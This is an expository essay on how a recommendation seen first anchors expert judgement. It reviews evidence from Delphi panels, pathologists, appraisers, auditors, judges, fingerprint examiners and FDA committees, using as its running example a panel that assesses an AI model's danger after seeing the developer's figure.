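The Delphi method began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. Companies and government agencies later used it for forecasting and planning. By 1974 there may have been more than a thousand Delphi studies, according to the handbook *The Delphi Method* (edited by Linstone and Turoff, 1975).

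Delphi's designers wanted something better than a committee meeting. Dalkey's 1969 RAND report, *The Delphi Method*, describes three faults of meetings. The person who talks most strongly influences the group's opinion, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion is what Dalkey calls noise, talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group and does nothing to solve the problem. People also change their judgements under pressure to agree with everyone else.

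### A Delphi exercise, round by round

Suppose an organiser wants the nine experts to estimate the probability that the new model passes the danger threshold. In classical Delphi, the first round has no fixed questions. The experts say which issues matter, and the organiser turns their answers into a questionnaire. This gives them a chance to object to questions they find unbalanced or incomplete. But Rowe and Wright (2001) point out in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that experiments on Delphi always skip this round, as do most practical exercises.

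Each expert then answers the questionnaire alone, and the organiser removes the names. If the organiser keeps these first answers unchanged, they are sealed estimates. Anonymity in Delphi is meant to limit the influence of dominant individuals, because panellists cannot tell which answers came from a senior or talkative member.

Next, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half. Experts whose answers fall outside that range may have to give reasons, which the organiser passes on without names. The experts exchange nothing else, which keeps out most irrelevant discussion.

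The experts then see the summary and answer again. They can change their minds without losing face, since nobody knows what they said before. After two or three rounds, the organiser takes the median or mean of the latest answers as the panel's answer, and nobody has to endorse it. Dalkey regards this as the protection against pressure to conform, since opinions can still differ widely at the end and every member's answer counts towards the result.

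Agreement among the panel is a poor reason to stop, though organisers often wait for it. Rowe and Wright recommend stopping when the answers are stable, even if they still differ. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook, suggest stopping when the distribution of answers changes by less than 15% from one round to the next. A panel with two camps can then report that division, which might be the most useful thing a decision-maker could learn from it.

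### What the variants change

Several later methods keep the private first estimate but change what happens after it. In the nominal group technique, panellists discuss their estimates aloud before answering again in private. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also has experts discuss their estimates before giving a second one in private. They usually give a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess, which encourages them to think about both ends of the range.

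In workshops that use SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first review a shared dossier of evidence and privately write down their judgements. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator and agree on a probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

Software teams use planning poker to estimate how much work a task needs. Each member places a numbered card face down, and everyone turns their cards over together. The people with the highest and lowest numbers explain their choices, and the team estimates again until the numbers are close. Revealing the cards together prevents the first number spoken from anchoring the rest of the team.

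| Method | What follows the private first estimate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | An anonymous written summary, sometimes with reasons | Median or mean of the last private estimates |
| Nominal group technique | Open discussion | Average of new private estimates |
| IDEA | Discussion of the panel's anonymised estimates | Average of new private estimates |
| SHELF | A discussion led by a facilitator | A distribution the group agrees on |
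| Planning poker | Simultaneous reveal, then explanations from the extremes | A number the team converges on |

Discussion could help experts explain their judgements, but it also lets talkative panellists influence the others again. The evidence favours neither approach. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique, which includes discussion. Two found the nominal group technique more accurate, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

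### How much accuracy the methods add

Rowe and Wright counted studies that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with one tie. Compared with a simple average of estimates from people who never interacted, it was more accurate in twelve comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties. These counts don't measure how large the differences were, and Rowe and Wright call Delphi only "somewhat more accurate" than simple averaging. Many of the studies also used students and simplified versions of the method.

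In Dalkey's 1968 experiments at RAND, eleven groups of 11 to 30 people estimated quantities that they were unlikely to know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Most participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. After one round of feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. In every group, at least as many medians improved as worsened.

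If everyone simply moved to the median, the median would stay where it was, so its improvement needs another explanation. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be near the middle of the group and were more accurate than people who changed theirs. When the less accurate people moved towards the group, the group's average moved towards the answers of the more accurate people who hadn't changed.

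This explained only part of the gain. People also changed their answers more when their first answers were further from the truth, even among those equally far from the median, so the feedback must have prompted some of them to use knowledge they had not used before. However, Dalkey found that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the truth. The answers converged a lot, while the median improved only slightly. A narrow spread was a fairly good sign of a small error in the first round, but in the second round the typical error was larger for any given spread, because some of the agreement came from people copying the summary.

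Dalkey also tested whether people would improve just by thinking again. In two experiments with 20 questions each, groups answered a second time without feedback. Their medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. Rowe and Wright, however, cite later experiments in which groups without feedback did at least as well as groups with it. They suspect that the feedback in those experiments gave too little information, since it usually consisted of averages alone.

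Rowe and Wright compared three conditions: no feedback, feedback of averages, and feedback of other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who received reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, whereas the other groups' changes did not. Experts can check the reasons they are given, so any agreement they reach can be informed and add evidence, whereas an average shows them only where the others stand.

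Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons. In his experiment, only people whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote reasons. The others read these alongside the median and quartiles, and may have paid more attention to those figures than to the reasons. The type of question may also matter, because students guessing at almanac facts have little to argue about.

Expertise also affects the result. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment in which panels of computing company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them. The nine experts know the technology but not this kind of probability, so they fall between these two cases.

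### Who changes their mind

Revision helps most if the people who revise are the ones who are wrong. In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff's handbook, Mulgrave and Ducanis describe a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, in which they compared the most dogmatic members of the class with the least dogmatic. Depending on the group and the type of question, students changed 51% to 76% of the answers outside the middle half of responses in the second round, compared with 13% to 30% of those inside it.

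The dogmatic students changed their answers more often than the others. Mulgrave and Ducanis had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority and that the group median was the only one available. But in the second round, the dogmatic students held on to their answers more firmly when the questions were about subjects on which they could consider themselves expert.

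Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found much more resistance to changing answers. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After answering each question, participants read 6 to 18 answers, with reasons, that the researchers had selected from an earlier group. In every case, two-thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own. Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten.

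People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were more likely to change their answers, but those who had been less confident at the start were not. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so accuracy did not improve overall. This is discouraging for an official who hopes that discussion will correct a panel, because the less certain experts may not be the ones who change their answers, and those who do may be giving up a correct one.

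The yes-or-no questions probably account for some of the resistance. Someone who has answered "yes" can only change by reversing the answer, whereas an expert who has written 10% can easily move to 9%. A median also gives people a precise number to move towards, which Bolger and colleagues did not provide. They did provide reasons, which had also made Rowe and Wright's participants slower to change.

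### The summary is an anchor too

An expert who revises an estimate after reading the panel's median has seen a value before judging, just as with the developer's 2% in the first round. *The Delphi Technique* (Hsu and Sandford, 2007) includes unintentionally guiding feedback among the risks that organisers should consider. Organisers can measure this influence most cleanly by returning a false summary, because any movement towards it cannot come from the panel's real views.

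Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi on the goals of a school of education. Participants rated one goal below average, but the organisers reported a falsely high rating for it. In the next round, participants rated it above average.

Scheibe and colleagues had 21 participants rate the importance of nine goals for a proposed transport link, such as safety and low construction costs, on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they showed participants the true distribution of ratings for eight goals and a false one for the ninth, keeping costs low. They measured change between rounds as the smallest share of participants who must have changed their ratings to produce the new distribution. That share was 38% (eight people) for the goal with the false distribution and between 2% and 26% for the others.

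The participants then saw the true results of the second round, and their third-round ratings of the altered goal largely returned to where they had started, though a small shift remained until the end of the exercise. The harm from a false summary can therefore be limited if a true one follows. But with 21 people and one altered goal, the experiment was too small to show how large the effect would usually be, and ratings for some unaltered goals also moved a good deal.

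A larger experiment in the 1970s had a better comparison. Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for a business degree, took part in a Delphi on thirty factual statements. One group received false summaries for fifteen of the statements and the other group for the remaining fifteen, so each group served as a control for the other. The false summaries were highly successful in moving answers to the chosen values, and more so with additional rounds. A similar exercise on value judgements had the same result.

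Military officers may have had no special knowledge of the facts in question. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) chose people with more than enough background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. Most of them still moved towards a false group answer, and repeating the rounds strengthened the effect. Their training did not prevent this, although estimating an area by eye may depend less on training than judging safety test results does.

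Tolon's participants mostly became more confident over the rounds, while the misled officers in the other experiment became less confident overall. So an official could not rely on falling confidence as a warning that the feedback was misleading the panel.

In Bolger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants seldom gave way to the majority. That majority was again manufactured, since two-thirds of the answers they saw contradicted theirs whatever they had said. This suggests that the danger is greatest when the summary is a bare number and the expert's answer is a number too. Delphi feedback usually takes this form, and so does the question facing the nine experts.

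### The recommendation arrives before the seal

Sealing does not protect the nine experts' estimates from the 2% in the briefing, because the experts see that figure before they write their estimates. Anonymity reduces only their reluctance to contradict the developer. The variants have the same weakness, since a SHELF dossier could include the developer's figure, and a software team could hear what the client hopes to pay before anyone chooses a card.

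Dalkey ran the RAND experiments as closed sessions, in which the students had only their own background knowledge and the group's feedback. The results show that Delphi can improve on opinions formed separately, but the experiments could not test its effect on opinions that a briefing has already pushed in the same direction.

Research on software estimation comes closer to the situation of experts who see a recommendation first. Magne Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg (2004) told people estimating the effort for a software project how much effort the client expected. This had a large effect on their estimates, even when the researchers warned them that the client's figure was no guide to the work needed. The estimators either did not notice the effect or thought it was small. Hiding their estimates from one another would not have helped, because the influence came from the client's figure, not from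 other estimators. If a planning poker team hears such a figure before estimating, its members might turn over similar cards and take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

Feedback makes the problem harder to see. After reading the briefing, the nine experts seal estimates that are expected to average 6.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the organiser's summary will typically show a median of 6.8%, with the middle half between 4.4% and 9.2%. Without the developer's figure, it would have shown a median of 10% and a middle half between 6% and 14%. Because the summary doesn't mention the developer, an expert reading it sees 6.8% as the conclusion nine colleagues reached separately, which seems to confirm that the risk is lower than the expert might otherwise have thought.

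If each expert now moves 30% of the way towards the panel's average, that average remains 6.8%, because the estimates above it fall by as much in total as those below it rise. The standard deviation falls from 3.6 points to 2.5, and the calculated standard error falls from 1.2 points to about 0.8, but the panel's actual typical error is still 3.4 points.

| | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
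| Expected panel average | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Spread of the answers | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Apparent standard error | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Actual typical error | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |

Through the summary, the developer's figure can also influence an expert who had resisted it. If one of the nine ignored the 2% and sealed an estimate of 10%, while the other eight behaved as before, this expert would see a panel median of about 7% and move 30% of the way towards it, to 9.1%. This move covers about 11% of the distance from 10% to the developer's 2%. The same would happen to an expert who had never read the developer's figure.

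Worse, the part of Delphi that improved the medians at RAND depends on people near the middle being more accurate than those at the edges. A shared anchor can make this untrue. An expert who seals the correct answer of 10% is above the upper quartile of 9.2%, and so belongs to the group that changed their answers most often in Mulgrave and Ducanis's experiment. An expert who seals 6.8% is more than 3 percentage points too low but gets no sign of the error.

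A researcher could test directly whether Delphi reduces this kind of anchoring by comparing, round by round, a panel that had read a figure of 2% with one that had read 20%. If each expert moved only towards the centre of their own panel, the estimates within each panel would get closer together, but the two panels' averages would not change and the anchoring index would remain at 0.4.

A real panel could do better than this if its members exchanged reasons as well as numbers. In the classical procedure, an expert whose answer falls outside the middle half is asked to explain it, so the expert at 10% might mention a dangerous task that the developer never tested. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) found that groups became significantly more accurate, and people changed more of their answers, when they received a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles. But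 somebody has to find the missing fact first, and if reading the 2% led all nine experts to search mainly for signs of safety, their reasons will probably include few facts that could correct that figure.

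## What happens when an institution's opinion comes first

A pathologist giving a second opinion has usually read the first one, an appraiser valuing a house knows the agreed price, and an auditor starts from the company's own accounts. Researchers have compared how such professionals judge with and without the earlier opinion. The results are hard to interpret without knowing whether that opinion was informative, because experts can reasonably trust an informative opinion, and only a shift toward an arbitrary one can be attributed to bias. It also matters whether the expert stood to gain by agreeing.

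### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Joann Elmore and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, the physicians who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, and reported it in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). Each participant read 18 biopsies and sorted each into one of five classes, from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, the participants read the same slides again. The researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for a random subset of cases and told them that no earlier diagnosis was available for the rest.

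The diagnoses were real, but the researchers always chose one that differed from the participant's own first reading, and randomised whether it was more or less severe. Specialists often change their minds on a second reading anyway, so the cases with no earlier diagnosis served as the comparison. Participants were 52% more likely to raise the severity of their diagnosis if they had seen a more severe one, and 38% more likely to lower it if they had seen a less severe one.

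In this design, participants whose first reading was correct necessarily saw an incorrect diagnosis the second time. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, they were 96% more likely to switch to a more severe diagnosis than when they saw no earlier diagnosis, and 37% more likely to switch to a less severe one. The increases were smaller for participants whose first reading was wrong, at 46% and 32%.

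Before the trial, 31% of the participants had said that first opinions did not influence them. MDedge reports that seeing a more severe first diagnosis made these people 29% more likely to raise their own, and made those who admitted to some influence 64% more likely to do so, but the difference was not statistically significant. Less severe first diagnoses affected the two groups almost equally. The true effect may be larger than the trial found. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) mentions that some participants may have kept notes from their first reading, and that people may be less easily influenced in a test than at work.

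A single specialist is often wrong about these biopsies, so it is reasonable to move somewhat towards a colleague's diagnosis. The trial can't show whether doing so helps patients on balance, because it excluded every case in which the colleague would have agreed. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) come closer to answering that in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*. They used 100 biopsies to compare three readers working blind with three working in sequence, where the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw the first two. The final diagnosis was the one that at least two readers gave, or the middle one if all three differed.

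| | Blind readers | Readers who saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct (single reader: 65.3%) | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among cases where the final diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

So seeing the earlier diagnoses did not make the final one less accurate. This is roughly what the panel arithmetic would predict, since a recommendation about as accurate as the experts does little harm to such a small group. A colleague's opinion also doesn't consistently lean in one direction, unlike a figure from a developer that wants to release its product.

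Agreement was weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis when readers worked in sequence than when they were blind. These percentages imply that a unanimous diagnosis was wrong about 12% of the time with blind readers and 15% of the time with readers in sequence. In Goldman's terms, unanimity multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 3.4 with blind readers and by about 2.4 with readers in sequence. Yet the third reader in a sequence was more confident after agreeing with the first two, including when all three were wrong. In one case of invasive melanoma, 7 of 16 sequences ended with a diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and in 2 of those 7 all three readers had agreed on it.

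Kerr and colleagues drew the blind and sequential readings from two separate studies, so the comparison is not randomised. They suggest combining the two approaches by starting with a blind reading, then holding a discussion if the physicians disagree.

### House prices and appraisers

In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents and students tour a house and read packets of information about it that were identical except for the list price. EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that agents who saw a list price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Dividing the $14,550 difference in valuations by the $30,000 difference in list prices gives an anchoring index of 0.49 (calculated here from averages instead of medians). A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and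 cognitive ability*, found an index of 0.67 for agents.

The researchers chose these prices, but the agents didn't know that. A real list price usually reflects what a seller and another agent think a house is worth, so the agents had reason to give it some weight. The experiment shows how strongly a false recommendation can influence professionals who think it is genuine, but it doesn't show how much of that influence is bias.

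Property appraisers sometimes resist the influence of an earlier valuation. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact*, asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant piece of industrial land, and gave some of them an anonymous expert's previous estimate. Their valuations moved toward that estimate, but the effect was not statistically significant. In the follow-up study, *How valuers use the value opinions of others* (1997), appraisers valued a property in an area they did not know, and the earlier valuation did influence them. This agrees with the finding that anchoring is weaker when people know more about the quantity they are estimating, and it suggests that experts will rely most on an institution's view when the question is new to them.

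Outside the laboratory, the contract price is a much stronger influence. When someone in the United States applies for a mortgage, the lender orders an appraisal to check that the house is worth enough to secure the loan. The appraiser receives the contract, so they know the price the buyer and seller agreed on. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) found 8,533 houses that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, with no alterations in between. Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that had acquired the houses through foreclosure, ordered the first valuation before putting them on the market. A buyer's lender ordered the second after there was a contract.

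| Compared with the contract price | Appraiser did not know the price | Appraiser knew the price |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation at or above it | 44.7% | 92.7% |
| Valuation exactly equal to it | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Valuation within 10% of it | 60.6% | 84.3% |

Adjusted for rising local prices, the second valuation was 4.2% higher on average, or about $6,500 on a typical house in the sample. Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2% to 8.3% in the published version of the study.

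The appraisers' working papers show how they reached their valuations. An appraiser picks recent sales of similar houses, adjusts each sale price for differences such as an extra bathroom, and then decides how much weight to give each one. Appraisers who knew the contract price used fewer comparable sales (3.8 on average, compared with 6.4) and adjusted them to higher values. They also rated the same house as being in better condition. If a plain average of the adjusted sales would have come out just under the contract price, they nearly always gave more weight to the higher ones, but they rarely did so if the average was already above the price. Each choice was defensible, so someone reading a single report would see a careful argument for a number the appraiser had known from the start. In an experiment with American appraisers and British valuers, Gallimore and Wolverton similarly found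 that knowing the price influenced both the choice of comparable sales and the final valuation.

The comparison was not randomised, and the two appraisers had different clients with different purposes. The contract price is also informative, because a real buyer has offered it for the house. Of the informed valuations, 73.5% were above the price and only 7.3% were below it. Reasonable trust in the price would have pulled valuations towards it from both sides and left many slightly below. A valuation below the price can wreck the sale, while one above it has no immediate consequences, so the pattern looks more like a wish to let the sale go through than deference to the market.

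### Auditors and management's figure

Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will never be paid. Management makes these estimates and the auditor decides whether they are reasonable. The auditor therefore nearly always starts from a recommendation by the company being audited, which also pays the auditor's fee.

Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle showed in 1981 that auditors are susceptible to arbitrary numbers. They asked one group whether significant fraud by executives occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies, and another group whether it occurred in more than 200. Both groups then estimated the actual rate. The averages were about 17 and 43 per 1,000. The anchoring index was only 0.14, but the second average was two and a half times the first. A year later, William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker gave auditors a client's past results and its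 unaudited current ones, and asked how far a ratio would have to stray before they would investigate it. The auditors' limits shifted towards the unaudited figures they were meant to be checking.

American audit standards offer three ways to test an estimate. Auditors can examine management's process, including its data, method and assumptions. They can wait for later events that reveal the answer, such as whether customers paid. Or they can calculate their own figure or range, called an independent expectation, and compare management's figure with it. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous (2015) interviewed experienced auditors about complex estimates and found that most audits relied on checking management's model piece by piece. This makes it hard to notice that the model as a whole is wrong or leaves something out.

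An independent expectation is the closest of the three to a panel that works from the evidence alone, but it is not fully independent. The standard lets auditors build it from management's data and assumptions if they test these first, and does not bar them from seeing management's answer. An auditor who knows that management's answer is $50 million can choose reasonable assumptions that produce a similar figure, much as appraisers choose among comparable sales.

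Using a range weakens the check further. Suppose an auditor's best estimate of the bad debts is $58 million, with a reasonable range of $49 million to $67 million. If management's figure is $50 million, the auditor accepts it because it is inside the range, although it is $8 million below the best estimate. If management had said $40 million, the auditor would count only the $9 million gap between that and the bottom of the range as a misstatement, and correcting it would bring the accounts to $49 million. Management's figure determines which end of the range the accounts end up near.

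### Judges and a number from the dice

Criminal sentencing provides the best evidence that seeing a number first biases professionals beyond any reasonable trust in its source. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges read a case file along with a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. The researchers told the judges that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer.

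Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported three studies of sentencing in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In the first, legal professionals imagined a call from a journalist who asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. Their sentences averaged about 25 months when the journalist said one year and 33 months when the journalist said three. In the second study, the researchers told participants that the prosecutor's demand for a shoplifter's sentence, either 3 or 9 months, had been set at random. Sentences averaged 4.0 months after the lower demand and 6.1 months after the higher one.

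In the third study, the participants, mostly junior lawyers, produced the demand themselves by throwing a pair of dice, so they had no reason to think it reflected anything about the shoplifter. The dice were loaded to give a total of 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who threw a 9 gave 7.8 months.

| Who judged | What they saw first | Reason to trust it | Anchoring index |
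|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate agents | List price of $119,900 or $149,900 | It looked genuine | 0.49 |
| Auditors | Fraud rate of 10 or 200 per 1,000 | Very little | 0.14 |
| Judges | Student's demand of 12 or 34 months | Very little | About 0.36 |
| Legal professionals | Journalist's question about 1 or 3 years | Very little | 0.33 |
| Legal professionals | Demand of 3 or 9 months, set at random | None | 0.34 |
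| Mostly junior lawyers | Own dice throw of 3 or 9 | None | 0.42 |

The index doesn't fall towards zero in the last two rows, although it should if reasonable trust explained most of the influence. But these were small studies of written cases, with no lawyers' arguments to consider and no defendant present. The index also depends on how far apart the anchors are. The figure for auditors is low partly because their high anchor was 20 times the low one.

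In a real trial, the defence can reply with its own demand. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a review of the legal research, which found that such counter-anchors have some effect but do not substantially reduce the effect of the first demand. The same review found somewhat weaker anchoring in criminal cases than in civil ones. The finding on counter-anchors suggests that adding a critic's figure to a briefing would not do much to offset a developer's figure, and the experts would then share two anchors.

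### Fingerprint verification and the Mayfield case

When a fingerprint examiner decides that a print from a crime scene came from a particular person, a second examiner normally verifies the match. Traditionally, the verifier knows what the first examiner concluded.

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators with a fingerprint on it and sent an image to the FBI, whose computer search returned 20 possible matches. An FBI examiner matched the print to the fourth candidate, Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A fingerprint expert appointed by the court then examined the prints for the defence and also confirmed the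 match. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

Four experts wrongly matched a crime-scene print to Mayfield, and three of them knew the first one's conclusion before they looked. The US Justice Department's Inspector General found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the true source's, so even blind examiners might have been misled. He also found that the examiners had reasoned in a circle, because after seeing Mayfield's print they began to find features in the blurred crime-scene print that they had not marked before. The FBI's own review noted that the first examiner was a highly respected supervisor and that colleagues were not expected to disagree.

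The Spanish examiners also knew that the FBI had named Mayfield, but they rejected the match. They worked for a different institution and had no senior colleague to contradict. In the FBI laboratory, reluctance to disagree may have mattered as much as any effect the earlier conclusion had on what the examiners could see.

Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) used the case in a small experiment. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in real casework some years earlier, but presented it as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. They asked the examiners to disregard this and judge only the prints. Three said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one stood by the original conclusion. The supposed verdict was false, so following it can't have improved the examiners' accuracy.

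A larger study had a different result. Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint specialists verification tasks and told some of them what an earlier examiner had concluded. Those who were told became more cautious, reaching fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones than the control group. However, participants who know they are in a study may suspect a trap, and the FBI's verifiers had no reason to suspect one.

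### Committees that vote in turn or all at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve certain drugs and devices. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the agency began to move its committees to simultaneous voting, in which everyone votes before seeing any result and the chair then reads out each member's name and vote. According to the FDA's guidance, the change is meant to stop earlier votes from influencing later ones.

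The danger is an information cascade, which can make a committee less accurate. In a simple model, each of 11 members has a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If they all vote at the same time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If they vote in turn and each sensibly takes the earlier votes into account, then once the first two agree, everyone after them should vote the same way, whatever their own opinion. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and when they split, the next two decide in the same way. The committee is therefore right only about 84% of the time.

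Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord fitted a statistical model to FDA committee votes to separate members who followed earlier voters from members who simply agreed on the evidence. They found that herding occurred under sequential voting. That distinction depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody recorded what each member thought before the voting began.

Committee members vote simultaneously at the end of a public meeting, after hours of presentations and discussion, so their votes do not record what they thought before hearing from others. They still receive two briefing documents before the meeting, one from the company and one from FDA staff. The staff document typically carries a notice that it may contain individual reviewers' conclusions and recommendations, which may not be the agency's final position. The FDA also writes the question the committee votes on.

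In the model, if the briefing is misleading for one drug in five and each member is right only 30% of the time on those drugs, a simultaneous vote would be right 75% of the time overall instead of 92%.

The briefing also makes agreement between the committee and the agency hard to interpret. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against 22% of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. The voting record alone can't show whether the two agreed in the other 78% because the agency listened to its advisers, because both read the evidence correctly, or because the advisers had absorbed the staff's view before voting.

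### Anchoring and the incentive to agree

Anchoring changes an expert's opinion, but pressure to agree may change only what the expert reports. The lawyers who threw dice gained nothing by matching the numbers they rolled, and the dermatopathologists gained nothing by agreeing with the opinion they saw first. Their results are therefore evidence of anchoring, though the dermatopathologists' results also reflect reasonable trust in that first opinion. Appraisers and auditors work for people who care about the answer, so their results may also reflect pressure to agree.

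*A Taxonomic Field Investigation into Induced Bias in Residential Real Estate Appraisals* reviews several surveys in which appraisers described pressure from clients, including threats to withhold fees or future work. In one survey, appraisers admitted that they tended to give in, especially to important clients.

In *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues tried to measure how appraisers' relationships with lenders, loan officers and brokers affected 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017. When comparable sales averaged less than the contract price, appraisers brought the valuation up to the price 69% of the time by weighting the sales unequally. The same appraiser was 2.0 percentage points more likely to reach the price for the lender they worked with most often, 1.9 points for their most frequent loan officer and 2.4 points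 for their most frequent broker. With all three involved, the difference was 3.5 points. The effect was larger when the sales averaged at least 5% below the price, with the appraiser 17.8% more likely to reach it for their most frequent loan officer.

The difference of a few points between familiar and less familiar clients does not show that anchoring explains the rest of this very large effect. Nearly all clients want the sale to go through, and an appraiser who confirms the price for everyone, to avoid complaints and extra work, would show no difference between them.

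After the financial crisis of 2008, new rules barred lenders from pressuring appraisers and separated the staff who make loans from the staff who order appraisals, but appraisers still saw the contract price. The share of valuations at or above the sale price fell from a peak of 98% to 94% in 2009, then rose to 96% by 2015. Mayer and Nothaft (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, also found that the bias persisted in appraisals from 2015 and 2016. Many lenders now order appraisals through a management company. According to Eriksen and colleagues, using one made an appraiser only 3.3 percentage points less likely to raise a low valuation to the contract price.

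So loosening the link with the client while leaving the number in view achieved little. This could mean that seeing the number causes most of the bias, or that the rules never removed the pressure. There is direct evidence that some appraisers bias their valuations on purpose. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examined cases where one appraiser described the same comparable property in different reports. Some appeared to understate its features when they needed to justify a high contract price, because a high price for a seemingly worse house makes the house being valued look more valuable. Anchoring might affect which houses an appraiser thinks of, but it doesn't explain well why an appraiser would describe the same house differently in different reports.

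The two causes can also merge. Diaz and Hansz, in *Understanding the Behavioural Paradigm in Property Research*, suggest that some apparent anchoring may be an unconscious routine that professionals develop after years of pressure from clients. An appraiser who has learned that low valuations cause trouble may start from the contract price out of habit and believe this is good practice. Removing the pressure would not immediately change the habit.

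Hiding the recommendation addresses anchoring directly, but it only makes the pressure to please less precise. An appraiser who doesn't know the contract price can't deliberately match it, but they still know that lenders prefer high valuations and can round everything up. Similarly, even if the nine experts don't see the developer's 2%, they know that the developer wants to release its model and would like a low number. If each expert would have said 10% on average but lowers their answer by 3 points to stay on good terms with the developer, the panel's expected average is 7%. Its typical error is about 3.6 points, slightly worse than the 3.4 points when the experts had read the 2%.

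## What happens when an automated system's recommendation comes first

Experiments with automated advice show the effects of anchoring and trust with less interference from the wish to please. A radiologist can overrule software without offending anyone, whereas an appraiser who values a house below the contract price may lose a client. Some pressure can remain, because an employer that has paid for the software may expect its staff to follow it.

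### How software differs from a human adviser

An AI system can make the same mistake for every expert at every hospital that uses it, whereas a human adviser's mistakes usually reach only the people who consult that adviser. In the running example, the nine experts move 40% of the way towards advice with a typical error of 8 percentage points. If each expert consulted a different adviser, and the advisers' errors were unrelated, averaging would reduce the advisers' errors as well as the experts' own. The panel's typical error would then be 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points without advice. If all nine consulted the same system, it would be 3.4 points. A second panel would not reveal the system's mistake if its members used the same system.

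Software also tends to give answers that look precise. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave veterinary radiologists an AI tool that put a percentage on every possible finding in an X-ray. The researchers had to explain that these percentages might not match how often the findings were actually present. A colleague would more likely have said "probably", which doesn't look like a measured frequency.

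Experts can trust an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the system's output instead of checking for oneself. People then miss problems the system failed to flag and accept its wrong outputs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often stop trusting it, even if it is more accurate than they are.

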